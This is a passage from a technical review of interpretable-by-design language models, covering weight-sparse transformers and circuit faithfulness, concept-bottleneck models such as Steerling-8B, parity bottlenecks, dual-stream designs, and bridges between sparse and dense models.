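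The third circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 adds them into a bracket detector. This head's queries and keys hardly vary, so it attends equally to every token and computes the detector's average over the whole text. The average measures nesting depth. If it exceeds a threshold, a head in layer 4 raises the score of the double bracket.

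An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets, so a long list could fool the model. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 20 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model fails on long nested lists, and that the failures follow the strength of the depth signal. They also made the model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

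The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is the most interesting result for anyone who wants to apply the method to ordinary transformers, because studying a readable model led to a correct prediction about unreadable ones. It is evidence about behaviour, though. The dense models may compute the same average, or they may lose track of brackets in long lists for some other reason. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, about as much as two dense models trained from different random seeds do, but agreement of this kind doesn't show that the mechanisms match either. (They tested the connection more directly with "bridges", trained maps between a sparse model and a dense one.)

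### Do the circuits describe the model?

A circuit can perform a task well without showing how the full model performs it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for this problem in two-layer models with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, trained on simple English stories. Drori first repeated the main comparison, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that required matching a pronoun to the gender of a name. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The basic finding that sparse models have smaller circuits therefore doesn't depend on counting edges.

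Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. After an opening clause with a female name, such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when", and after one with a male name it was "is". The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. On the real pronoun task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but the algorithm should not have found a small circuit for a behaviour the model has no reason to have learned.

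This can happen because switching off a node changes the model. Suppose that after a female name, one node adds 3 to the score of "when" and another subtracts 3. The two cancel in the full model, which doesn't predict "when". If the algorithm switches off the second node, the pruned model predicts "when", and the first node looks like part of a circuit for predicting it. With thousands of nodes, an optimiser can choose from many such combinations. Earlier studies that Drori cites found that masking alone could produce good performance on vision tasks, even in networks with random weights.

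Some nodes also had a different role after pruning. In one circuit, a node activated negatively on female names, whereas in the full model it activated positively on male names. Another node distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. In a pronoun circuit, the full model's attention head attended from the last word to the name, but the pruned head attended equally to every word. The pruned head still worked because its remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Someone reading the pruned circuit would therefore not see that the full model's head attends to the name.

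The most important failure in practice was that some pruned circuits behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. One task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the examples used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have been using mainly the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second name and gave nearly all the probability to the wrong pronoun on same-gender sentences. An analyst relying on one of these circuits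 would wrongly expect the full model to fail on those sentences.

### What is at fault

Drori's experiments did not exactly replicate the original ones. Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, though one commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. Drori accepts that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. Drori's models were also very small. So the nonsense result doesn't prove that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong.

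It does weaken one of their arguments. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test. If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, exchanging them should not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, neither should replacing the node's value with any value it takes on other text. Mean ablation tests only one replacement value. They argued that this was not a serious problem, since unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for a random ablation, but pruning searches for the ablations that help. Their check that the circuit is necessary doesn't resolve this, because a node can be necessary for a task and still do a different job in the full model than in the circuit.

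Drori concludes that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. This seems right, since the choice of pruning method doesn't change the trained model's weights or axes. But pruning also produced the 16-fold figure, which is the main quantitative evidence that sparse training helps. Drori suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

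Pruning shortens the residual vector, and the final normalisation then scales it up by a larger factor, which can hide the effect of missing nodes. If 100 nodes each contribute a little toward the right answer, a circuit with only a few of them can still give a confident prediction. Drori prevented this with a simple change, using the full model's scaling factors in the pruned model, and the circuits became much larger. The change improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another, so it does not solve the whole problem.

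A commenter on Drori's post proposed a more general remedy. The analyst chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary searches for the combination of other nodes that raises the loss most when switched off. In the example above, the adversary would leave the node that subtracts 3 switched on, and the supposed circuit for "when" would fail. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each input. A weaker version switches off random subsets of the other nodes. Researchers already use ablations of this kind to train decompositions of a model's weights, as in *interpreting language model parameters*.

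### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to study individual weights instead of circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed a single MLP weight from a model and recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed. They then asked a language model to describe those places with a short Python function, such as one that checks whether the current token is *import* or *from*. Because only one weight changes at a time, there are no combinations of ablations for an optimiser to exploit. The description also has to hold across text like that in the whole training set, not just the examples in one task.

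To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description was true. If L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L₂ the loss with the weight restored in the described places, then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

A recovery of 1 means that the described places account for the weight's entire effect. Restoring the weight only in the other places should then give a result near 0. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75 for the described places and at most 0.25 for the others. The description also had to be true for no more than half of the text, because a description that is always true would have perfect recovery but be uninformative. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the "import or from" description had a recovery of 1, and the result for all other places was 0.

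The language model proposed 100 descriptions for each weight, and the researchers kept the best. With so many candidates, some of the chosen descriptions could fit the original text by chance, so the researchers scored them again on new text. A stricter "robust" rate requires a reliably high average score over ten separate samples of new text.

| Model | Interpretable on one new sample | Robust over ten samples |
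|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, gives the first column as 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The longer paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches neither column of its results. The robust rates are safer to use because the choice of text sample accounted for about half of the variation between weights in Pythia, compared with 10–15% in the sparse models.

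The sparse models scored higher than the dense ones at every threshold and with all four language models that wrote descriptions. The percentages are less certain, since changing the language model moved them by up to 30 points. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, and the robust rate is about six times higher for the sparse one. The dense models had very few weights whose removal changed the loss much, and small effects are harder to describe, which may explain some of this difference.

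Single weights can reveal detail that a neuron's overall activity hides. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions link separate weights to one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Another weight, in the string-closing circuit, affects the prediction of a closing quote only while a string is still open. No description based on the current token alone could explain this weight, but one that used up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

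Most nonzero weights still have no reliable description, even in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of weights in these models are explained if the zeros are counted, but a zero weight takes no part in the computation that needs explaining. Their descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some of the weights that failed may still have simple meanings, because a Python function that checks a few nearby tokens cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Sparse training supplies an interpretable set of coordinates in these models, and the researchers hope to use the same procedure on frontier models once somebody finds such coordinates for dense weights.

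### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units can't skip zeros scattered through a matrix. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Training takes additional compute because the optimiser needs gradients even for the zeroed weights, any of which might become nonzero again.

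Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect it to close, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring between arbitrary pairs of numbers. They conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible. Instead, they aim to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and hope that the same circuit patterns recur in dense models.

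That aim faces obstacles besides compute. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still included this limit when the paper appeared at ICML in 2026. On harder tasks, concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes also carried information in how strongly they were active, such as the bracket circuit's depth signal, which has different levels for no list, a flat list and a nested list. The researchers suggest that much wider models might separate the concepts better, but they also think capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

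One way to save compute would be to train a dense model normally and then delete most of its weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on vision transformers, which classify images. Deleting 70% of the weights left the circuit for an image class with about 3 times fewer weights, and deleting 90% left it with about 9 times fewer. But we would expect roughly this reduction from deleting weights throughout the model, and the circuits took up no smaller a share of the remaining weights. When circuits had to reproduce their models equally well, those in the pruned models were slightly larger than those in the dense one.

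These models kept 10% or 30% of their weights, far more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and part of the increase in circuit size depended on using mean ablation. Deleting many more weights might give a different result. Still, the experiment suggests that zeros are useful mainly when they are present during training. In a finished dense model, training has already fixed the directions that represent each concept, and deleting small weights does not align those directions with the axes.

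## Language models built around named concepts

Sparse training gives a model definite axes, but researchers still have to find out what each axis means. They can instead choose the meanings first and train the model to use them. Koh and colleagues introduced this idea for classifiers in 2020 with the *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input and then computes its answer from that list. A language model is harder to build this way because no list of concepts covers everything that helps to predict the next word.

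The main large-scale attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs trained and describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can work on several at once. Guide Labs also tested the design on ordinary next-token models.

### The concept module

In Steerling-8B, Guide Labs inserted a *concept module* between the last transformer layer and the output matrix. At each position, it splits the vector h from that layer into three parts:

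h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of the learned vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts. Each weight is a small network's estimate of how active the concept is, from 0 to 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unlabelled concepts. The residual, ε, is what remains of h.

Because the output matrix is linear, every token's score is the sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual. For example, suppose the concept "finance" has an activation of 0.5, and the dot product of its vector with the output row for "stock" is 4. "Finance" then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the score of "stock". If the other labelled concepts add 1, the unlabelled ones 1.5 and the residual 0.5, the total is 5. Removing "finance" and keeping everything else fixed lowers the score to exactly 3.

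These contributions do not depend on the axes of the residual stream, because rotating it rotates the concept vectors and the output rows together. The labels supply the coordinates and are the same in every training run, so two separately trained models have concepts with the same names. The concept vectors still overlap, because h has far fewer dimensions than there are concepts. Many sets of activations could therefore produce the same k, and the labels have to determine which set the model learns.

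The split is exact by definition, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the activations were random numbers, the residual would make up the difference and the three parts would still add up to h. One could write the same kind of sum for any dense transformer by choosing 33,732 directions and calling the rest a residual. Steerling differs because its training pushes the concepts to account for most of the prediction, partly by randomly dropping the residual.

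*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter design in which the output matrix received only k + u. Guide Labs later compared versions with and without the residual, and kept it because the model without it was much less capable. The output matrix in the finished model therefore receives the same h that it would receive without the module.

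### Where the labels come from

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one with language models. One model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million different tags. The company grouped these into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the final labels are topics, but about 130 cover tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

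To check the labels, the company showed people the words most typical of passages with a given label. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts 2.72. The generated names therefore describe the labelled text fairly well, but this study did not test what Steerling's activations represent.

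A label marks a concept as present somewhere in a passage but doesn't give its location. Training therefore combines the concept's activations on all the tokens into the probability that at least one token expresses it. If "finance" has activations of 0.5 and 0.2 on two tokens and 0 elsewhere, the combined probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and training moves this number toward the passage's label. Training also fits the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct labels. A further penalty discourages correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts.

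### The claim of a small constant cost

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax". They trained models of three sizes with and without the module, and the two versions of each model had nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training.

Guide Labs then ran a larger comparison of next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the module. It trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets and found the lowest loss for each budget. Ten times more compute lowered this loss by about 13% in next-token models without the module and 15% in those with it. For diffusion models, the reductions were 11% and 15%. All the Steerling results here, including these rates, are the company's own.

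The penalty therefore did not grow over the range tested, but the experiments don't show that it is constant. The list of concepts was the same size in every model, so the module made up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest models and probably makes the improvement look too steep. In their fitted curves, the loss of next-token models also levels off at 1.19 with the module and 1.86 without it. Taken literally, this would mean that the module eventually improves a model, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the curves very far.

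Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these experiments. Its loss was 2.72 nats, close to the 2.61 extrapolated from the curve for smaller concept models, so the loss of such models is fairly predictable. But measuring the module's effect on loss at this size would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without it. The company instead compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and its average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. This is a respectable result, although differences in training data also affect it.

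### Do the concepts improve with scale?

The company also measured the quality of the concepts and used the smaller models to predict the results for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | What it tests | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the module detects the labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts | 2.19 | 1.55 |
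| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the scores that does not come from the residual | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Alignment, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | Whether the tokens a concept promotes match its name | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with compute, but compute explained only 50–73% of the variation between models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) explained 62–94% of it by treating model size and training data separately. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and separating the two parts, while more data mainly improved the match between concepts and their names.

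Concept loss and concept contribution are easy to misread. Each passage has only a few of the 33,732 labels, so a model that gives every label a tiny probability already has a concept loss close to zero. Concept contribution counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so 0.876 is not the share of the prediction that comes from named concepts. It also adds up absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the final score equals the residual's contribution.

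Guide Labs tested more directly whether changing a concept changes what the model writes. Late in the main training run, it tried to steer the model toward 72 random concepts by adding each concept's vector to h in the layers before the module. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it was written. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength the researchers tried.

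The company attributes this result to the absence of such additions during training, and it later added training phases that included them. That explanation may be right, but the result also suggests that a vector can represent a concept at the output without representing it in the earlier layers.

### What the named concepts leave out

The layers before the module form an ordinary dense transformer and contain about 96% of the parameters. If such a model correctly completes "17 × 23 =", the module might attribute the answer to a concept called "arithmetic", but this would not explain how the model did the multiplication. In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The leading concepts include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", which describe the subject of the answer but not how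 the model arrived at it.

Guide Labs defines inherent interpretability as a "targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and says that it does not extend to every neuron or attention head. The split shows precisely which concepts contributed directly to a score, but explaining why those concepts were active is the same problem as in any dense model.

The names may also be incomplete. An activation is a continuous number, so it can carry more information than its label describes. Suppose the activation of "sports" is 0.8 in passages about women's sport and 0.9 in passages about men's. Both values mean that sport is present, but through the output matrix the difference could affect whether the model predicts "she" or "he". This is called *concept leakage*, and the company cites a 2021 paper on it by Mahinpei and colleagues. The calculated contribution of "sports" would still be correct,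 but a reader would not know that it included information about gender.

Several design choices address this problem. The concept loss ties each activation to its label. Early in training, the output matrix also receives the correct labels instead of the predicted activations, so it cannot use extra information in those activations. The unlabelled concepts probably help too, since a model that can encode gender there is less likely to encode it in "sports", although this moves the information into variables without names.

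These measures reduce leakage but do not rule it out. The model was given correct labels at every step at first, half the time by the end of the main run, and never by the end of the final training stage, because they aren't available when the model is in use. Without them, training to predict tokens can add other information to the activations. The correlation penalty doesn't prevent this, because it compares the labelled part with the unlabelled part, not each activation with its name. A better test would check whether the "sports" activation still predicts gender among passages with identical labels. None of the four measures in the table does this.

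### A fixed dictionary inside each layer

Steerling's module acts only at the end of the network, but *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a bottleneck before every MLP. Its model, the ParityTransformer, rewrites each MLP's input as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The MLP receives only this sum, with no residual.

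Storing a learned dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each direction from the feature's number. It converts the number to binary, and each coordinate depends on a fixed subset of the binary digits. The coordinate is positive if the subset contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first two digits is positive, while one that uses the first and third is negative. The subsets come from a method used in error-correcting codes, which keeps all the directions nearly perpendicular. A stream with 1,024 coordinates has room for about a million directions, and the cosine similarity between any two is at most about 0.06.

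Steerling starts with named concepts and learns a direction for each. In the ParityTransformer, the directions are fixed in advance and acquire their meanings during training. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire interpretable meanings if the model has to use only a few at a time. Someone still has to identify those meanings, and a single direction can have more than one. Positive and negative activations of the same feature usually represented unrelated things, so the researchers counted them as two features.

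The two ParityTransformers have about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 20 billion tokens. Dense models of the same sizes reached similar losses after 2.1 and 3.0 billion tokens. Each token also took about 1.5 times as long to process in the smaller ParityTransformer and 1.2 times as long in the larger one. Reaching a similar loss therefore takes about 14 times as long as with a dense model at the smaller size and 8 times as long at the larger, though the paper gives 8 to 14 times as its estimate for the larger size. This is a far smaller increase than weight-sparse training requires, but a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters would normally train on much more than 3 billion tokens, so the training time needed to match a fully trained one is unknown.

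The researchers compared the features with those that SAEs found in the matching dense models. On three well-studied behaviours, including the choice of a gendered pronoun, changing the model's answer required edits to fewer ParityTransformer features than SAE features. The advantage was smallest for a behaviour that depends mainly on attention, which has no bottleneck in this design. An early version with bottlenecks before attention reached a similar loss but seemed less interpretable. However, ParityTransformer's features scored worse than SAE features when a language model had to describe them, so they are not necessarily easier to understand, even though the model clearly uses them.

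### Separating the residual stream into parts

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides the residual stream according to which component writes to it. Attention writes only to a *token stream*, which starts as the input token embeddings, and the MLPs write only to a *context stream*, which starts at zero. Both read the sum of the two streams, except that attention copies its values from the token stream alone. The design also gives each attention head its own section of the stream and limits how the sections mix. In the recommended version, a table with one number for each pair of heads controls how much information passes between them.

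The tests used models with 23 to 29 million parameters (the paper gives both figures) and school texts that are simpler than most web text. Validation loss was 2.42 with unrestricted mixing, 2.48 with the table, and 2.62 when neither attention nor the MLPs could mix the sections. The paper reports these differences as increases of 2.5% to 8%. But the baseline already had two streams, and splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3% in a separate test, so the total increase over an ordinary transformer is probably larger.

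Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The model therefore uses both, but these results don't show what either one represents. Kerce and Fox also made attention focus almost entirely on one token at a time. The loss rose by only 16% to 27%, which they take as evidence that the models learn discrete algorithms. The loss rose by 20% in the version with unrestricted mixing, so this robustness does not seem to come from separating the heads.

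*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), a companion paper, gives a clearer example of what separation can achieve. In its model, the token stream stays fixed and all updates go to the other stream. The best attention head for linking pronouns to nouns was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the best head in a standard transformer. The main difference was that the good heads were concentrated in the middle and later layers, while those in the standard model were scattered and harder to find.

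The design identifies which component wrote each part of the residual stream, but the coordinates within each part remain largely arbitrary. Even when the heads are fully separate, the rotation symmetry applies to almost all the axes within each head's section.

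## Converting a dense model or coupling it to a transparent one

Bilinear, weight-sparse and concept-based models get their coordinates during training. Researchers have tried two ways of applying the same methods to an existing dense model. They can either convert the model by changing its weights until it has a transparent structure, or leave it unchanged and couple it to a transparent model that learns to match its internal states.

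### Turning TinyLlama into a bilinear model

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers. Its MLPs use SwiGLU, which becomes bilinear without the swish function. They used a version of swish with an adjustable constant β:

swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−βz))

TinyLlama was trained with β = 1. At β = 0 the function is just z/2, so the layer is bilinear.

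Setting β to 0 changes the model considerably at first. A gate value of −3, which used to become about −0.14, now becomes −1.5, so a neuron that was almost off is suddenly active, and the model needs further training to recover. The researchers tried setting β to 0 immediately and lowering it gradually, and both methods reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens of web text, a tiny fraction of the 3 trillion used in TinyLlama's original training. A single graphics card was enough.

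| Model | Further training | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | None | 2.559 |
| Bilinear version | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear version | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |
| TinyLlama with SwiGLU kept | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |

The bilinear version has a lower loss than the original only because the original had trained on a different mix of text, so the fair comparison is with the last row, where TinyLlama kept SwiGLU and trained on the new text too. The bilinear version was 0.156 nats worse after the same amount of training and 0.060 worse after 500 million tokens. It was still improving at that point, whereas the SwiGLU version had stopped, so the gap might shrink further.

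Pearce and colleagues examined eigenvectors from small image classifiers and a one-layer model trained on children's stories, but they did not interpret the converted TinyLlama. An analysis of that model would still have to deal with softmax attention and would need output directions for the middle layers.

Even a successful analysis of the converted model might not explain the original TinyLlama. The researchers warn that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using and studying the bilinear version itself. That makes sense for a developer willing to deploy the bilinear version, but it leaves the dense model it replaces unexplained.

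### Making attention sparse after training

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) converted attention instead of MLPs by adding an on-off gate between every pair of tokens in each attention head. The probability that a gate is open depends on the dot product of the query and key, and a closed gate blocks all information between its two tokens. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and falls when it is above.

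The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from an original 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, with 0.22% and 0.44% of their attention connections open, respectively. The GPT-2 texts were 64 tokens long, so an average head passed information to fewer than one token in seven. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than in the original models.

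This conversion works at a much larger scale than weight-sparse training, probably because it doesn't need coordinates. A gate connects two positions in the text, and changing the axes of the queries and keys doesn't change their dot product. The converted model shows where information moves but not what the information is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as a limitation. Draye and colleagues add a training term that keeps the outputs close to the original model's, but the fine-tuned model can still compute them differently.

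### Splitting trained matrices into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to preserve the original computation more directly. They approximate a trained weight matrix W by a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. The values passed between A and B act as new units, each of which reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. An algorithm chooses the nonzero entries so that AB and W give similar results on a sample of the model's activations.

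They replaced one MLP matrix at a time in several models, the largest of which was Qwen3.5-27B. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors from the separate approximations accumulated, so they fine-tuned the nonzero values afterwards.

At the same loss, circuits made of units from the single-matrix replacements generally needed fewer connections than circuits made from *transcoders*, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using features that are rarely active. Finding the units also took less than 1% as much data. Exact factorisations without zeros did not give the same advantage, so the advantage depends on sparsity.

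Yan and colleagues rank units by their estimated effect on the task to choose a circuit. This leaves less room for accidental combinations than the trained pruning that Drori criticised. For a similar reason, Drori expects attribution graphs, a related method, to give more faithful circuits, because their selection does not directly optimise the task loss.

However, the factors this method finds depend on the model's coordinates. Every matrix it replaced in GPT-2 reads from or writes to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary apart from the effect of training with Adam. Rotating the stream would make the zeros on that side of each factorisation nonzero, so the algorithm would have to find new factors, probably with different units. Repeating the analysis after a random rotation would show how much the circuits depend on the model's original axes.

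### Bridges between a dense model and a sparse one

Coupling avoids this dependence by learning a translation between two models. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside *bridges* that connect it to an existing dense model, with one bridge before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge's encoder converts the dense model's residual vector into the sparse model's by applying a matrix and keeping only the largest values. Its decoder converts the sparse vector back with another matrix.

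The sparse model still learns to predict the next token, but training also includes three other terms:

- The encoder's output should be close to the sparse model's actual state, and the decoder's output close to the dense model's.
- If the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model finishes from the translated state, the predictions should match those of the dense model alone.
- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes.

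The mixed runs are useful because a translation can have a small error overall and still lose a small signal that the next layer depends on. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks and therefore 256 mixtures, so the researchers used only those that switch models once.

Bridges give the dense model coordinates taken from the sparse one. The decoder maps each channel of the sparse model's residual stream to a direction in the dense model's stream. The dense model's choice of axes doesn't matter, because rotating them only changes the matrices that the bridges learn. The sparse model can be wider than the dense one, and the directions then overlap, as they must in superposition.

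Gao and colleagues point out that a bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct activations, whereas the variables in a bridge also have to work as the internal states of a sparse network that predicts text. This constraint is stronger, but it does not guarantee that the dense model uses the same variables.

### Steering the dense model

To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and applied the translated change to a four-layer dense model. Suppose a channel is 2 at an opening double quote and −2 at an opening single quote. To make the double quote look like a single quote, they would add −4 times the channel's decoder direction to the dense model's activations at that token. At half strength, they would add −2 times the direction. They also rescaled the direction, because the bridges translate states before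 normalisation but they applied the change after it.

In the first experiment, the task was to close a string with the right quotation mark. Gao and colleagues picked a channel at the input to the last attention layer that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string and steered the channel toward its value for a single-quoted one. The probability of a single quote rose steeply.

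The second experiment used the Python phrases "while True", which should be followed by a colon, and "return True", which should be followed by a new line. The researchers trained a second sparse model, coupled it to the same dense model, and picked a channel at the input to the last MLP that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". Steering this channel from its "return True" value toward its "while True" value made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker. (The paper's text and axis label give this direction, but the figure caption reverses it.) Gao and colleagues say the result is consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

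These results show that a variable found in a readable model can correspond to a direction that affects an unreadable one. The quote experiment also provides evidence about the dense model's last attention layer, because the change can affect the output only through that layer.

### Does the dense model run the same circuit?

Successful steering doesn't show that the dense model runs the sparse circuit. Both experiments changed the input to a block in the last layer, so they give almost no evidence about how the dense model computed the variable in earlier layers. The dense model might combine weak signals from hundreds of neurons to find the quote type, while the sparse circuit uses two. The bridges translate only the residual stream, so individual neurons, queries and keys in the sparse circuit have no counterpart in the dense model.

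The training also makes some steering success likely, because the mixed runs reward the decoder for producing states from which the dense model predicts the right token. If the sparse state for a single-quoted string makes the dense model predict a single quote, moving most of the way toward that state should have a similar effect. Steering adds evidence that one channel carries much of the difference.

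If the bridges were perfect, the case for matching circuits would be much stronger, because each block of the sparse model would do the same job as the corresponding dense block on all the training text. The two could differ only in how they did it. The size of the remaining translation error therefore matters, but Gao and colleagues don't report it.

A stronger test would use a circuit in the sparse model to predict something new about the dense model, such as its errors. The bracket circuit is a good candidate because it measures nesting depth by averaging over the whole text. In the earlier example, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 2/n after n tokens, and the threshold is 0.15, so the model should start to fail at 14 tokens. If the bridge is used to double the depth signal in the dense model, it should start to fail at 27 tokens. That shift would not be particularly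 expected if the dense model loses track of long lists for some other reason. Gao and colleagues' attack with long lists did fool dense models, but those models were not coupled to the sparse one and their depth signal was not edited.

Another test is to remove the directions that correspond to the circuit's channels, which should harm the dense model on that task much more than removing the same number of other directions. Researchers could also couple several sparse models to one dense model and check whether the sparse models lead to the same directions and circuits. If the results differ, some of the circuits must come from the sparse models rather than the dense one. All these tests need a circuit that is faithful to the sparse model, and Drori's results suggest that researchers can't assume this.

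No such test of bridges seems to have appeared by late 2026. The 2026 ICML abstract still calls the results on dense models preliminary. Drori's published code can train bridges, but *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports no results from them. The Hugging Face user asher577 released *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a two-layer sparse model with bridges to a small dense model trained on simple stories, but its description gives only the training settings.

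### Two proposals for frontier models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, and the other is to find more efficient ways to train interpretable models. Gao and colleagues make two proposals for learning about frontier models that don't require a sparse model of the same size.

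Their first proposal uses the planned series of sparse models, which would reach the ability of GPT-3. Researchers would catalogue the circuit patterns, or motifs, that these models learn and look for them in frontier models. This assumes that transformers learn similar motifs whether their weights are sparse or dense, and at very different sizes.

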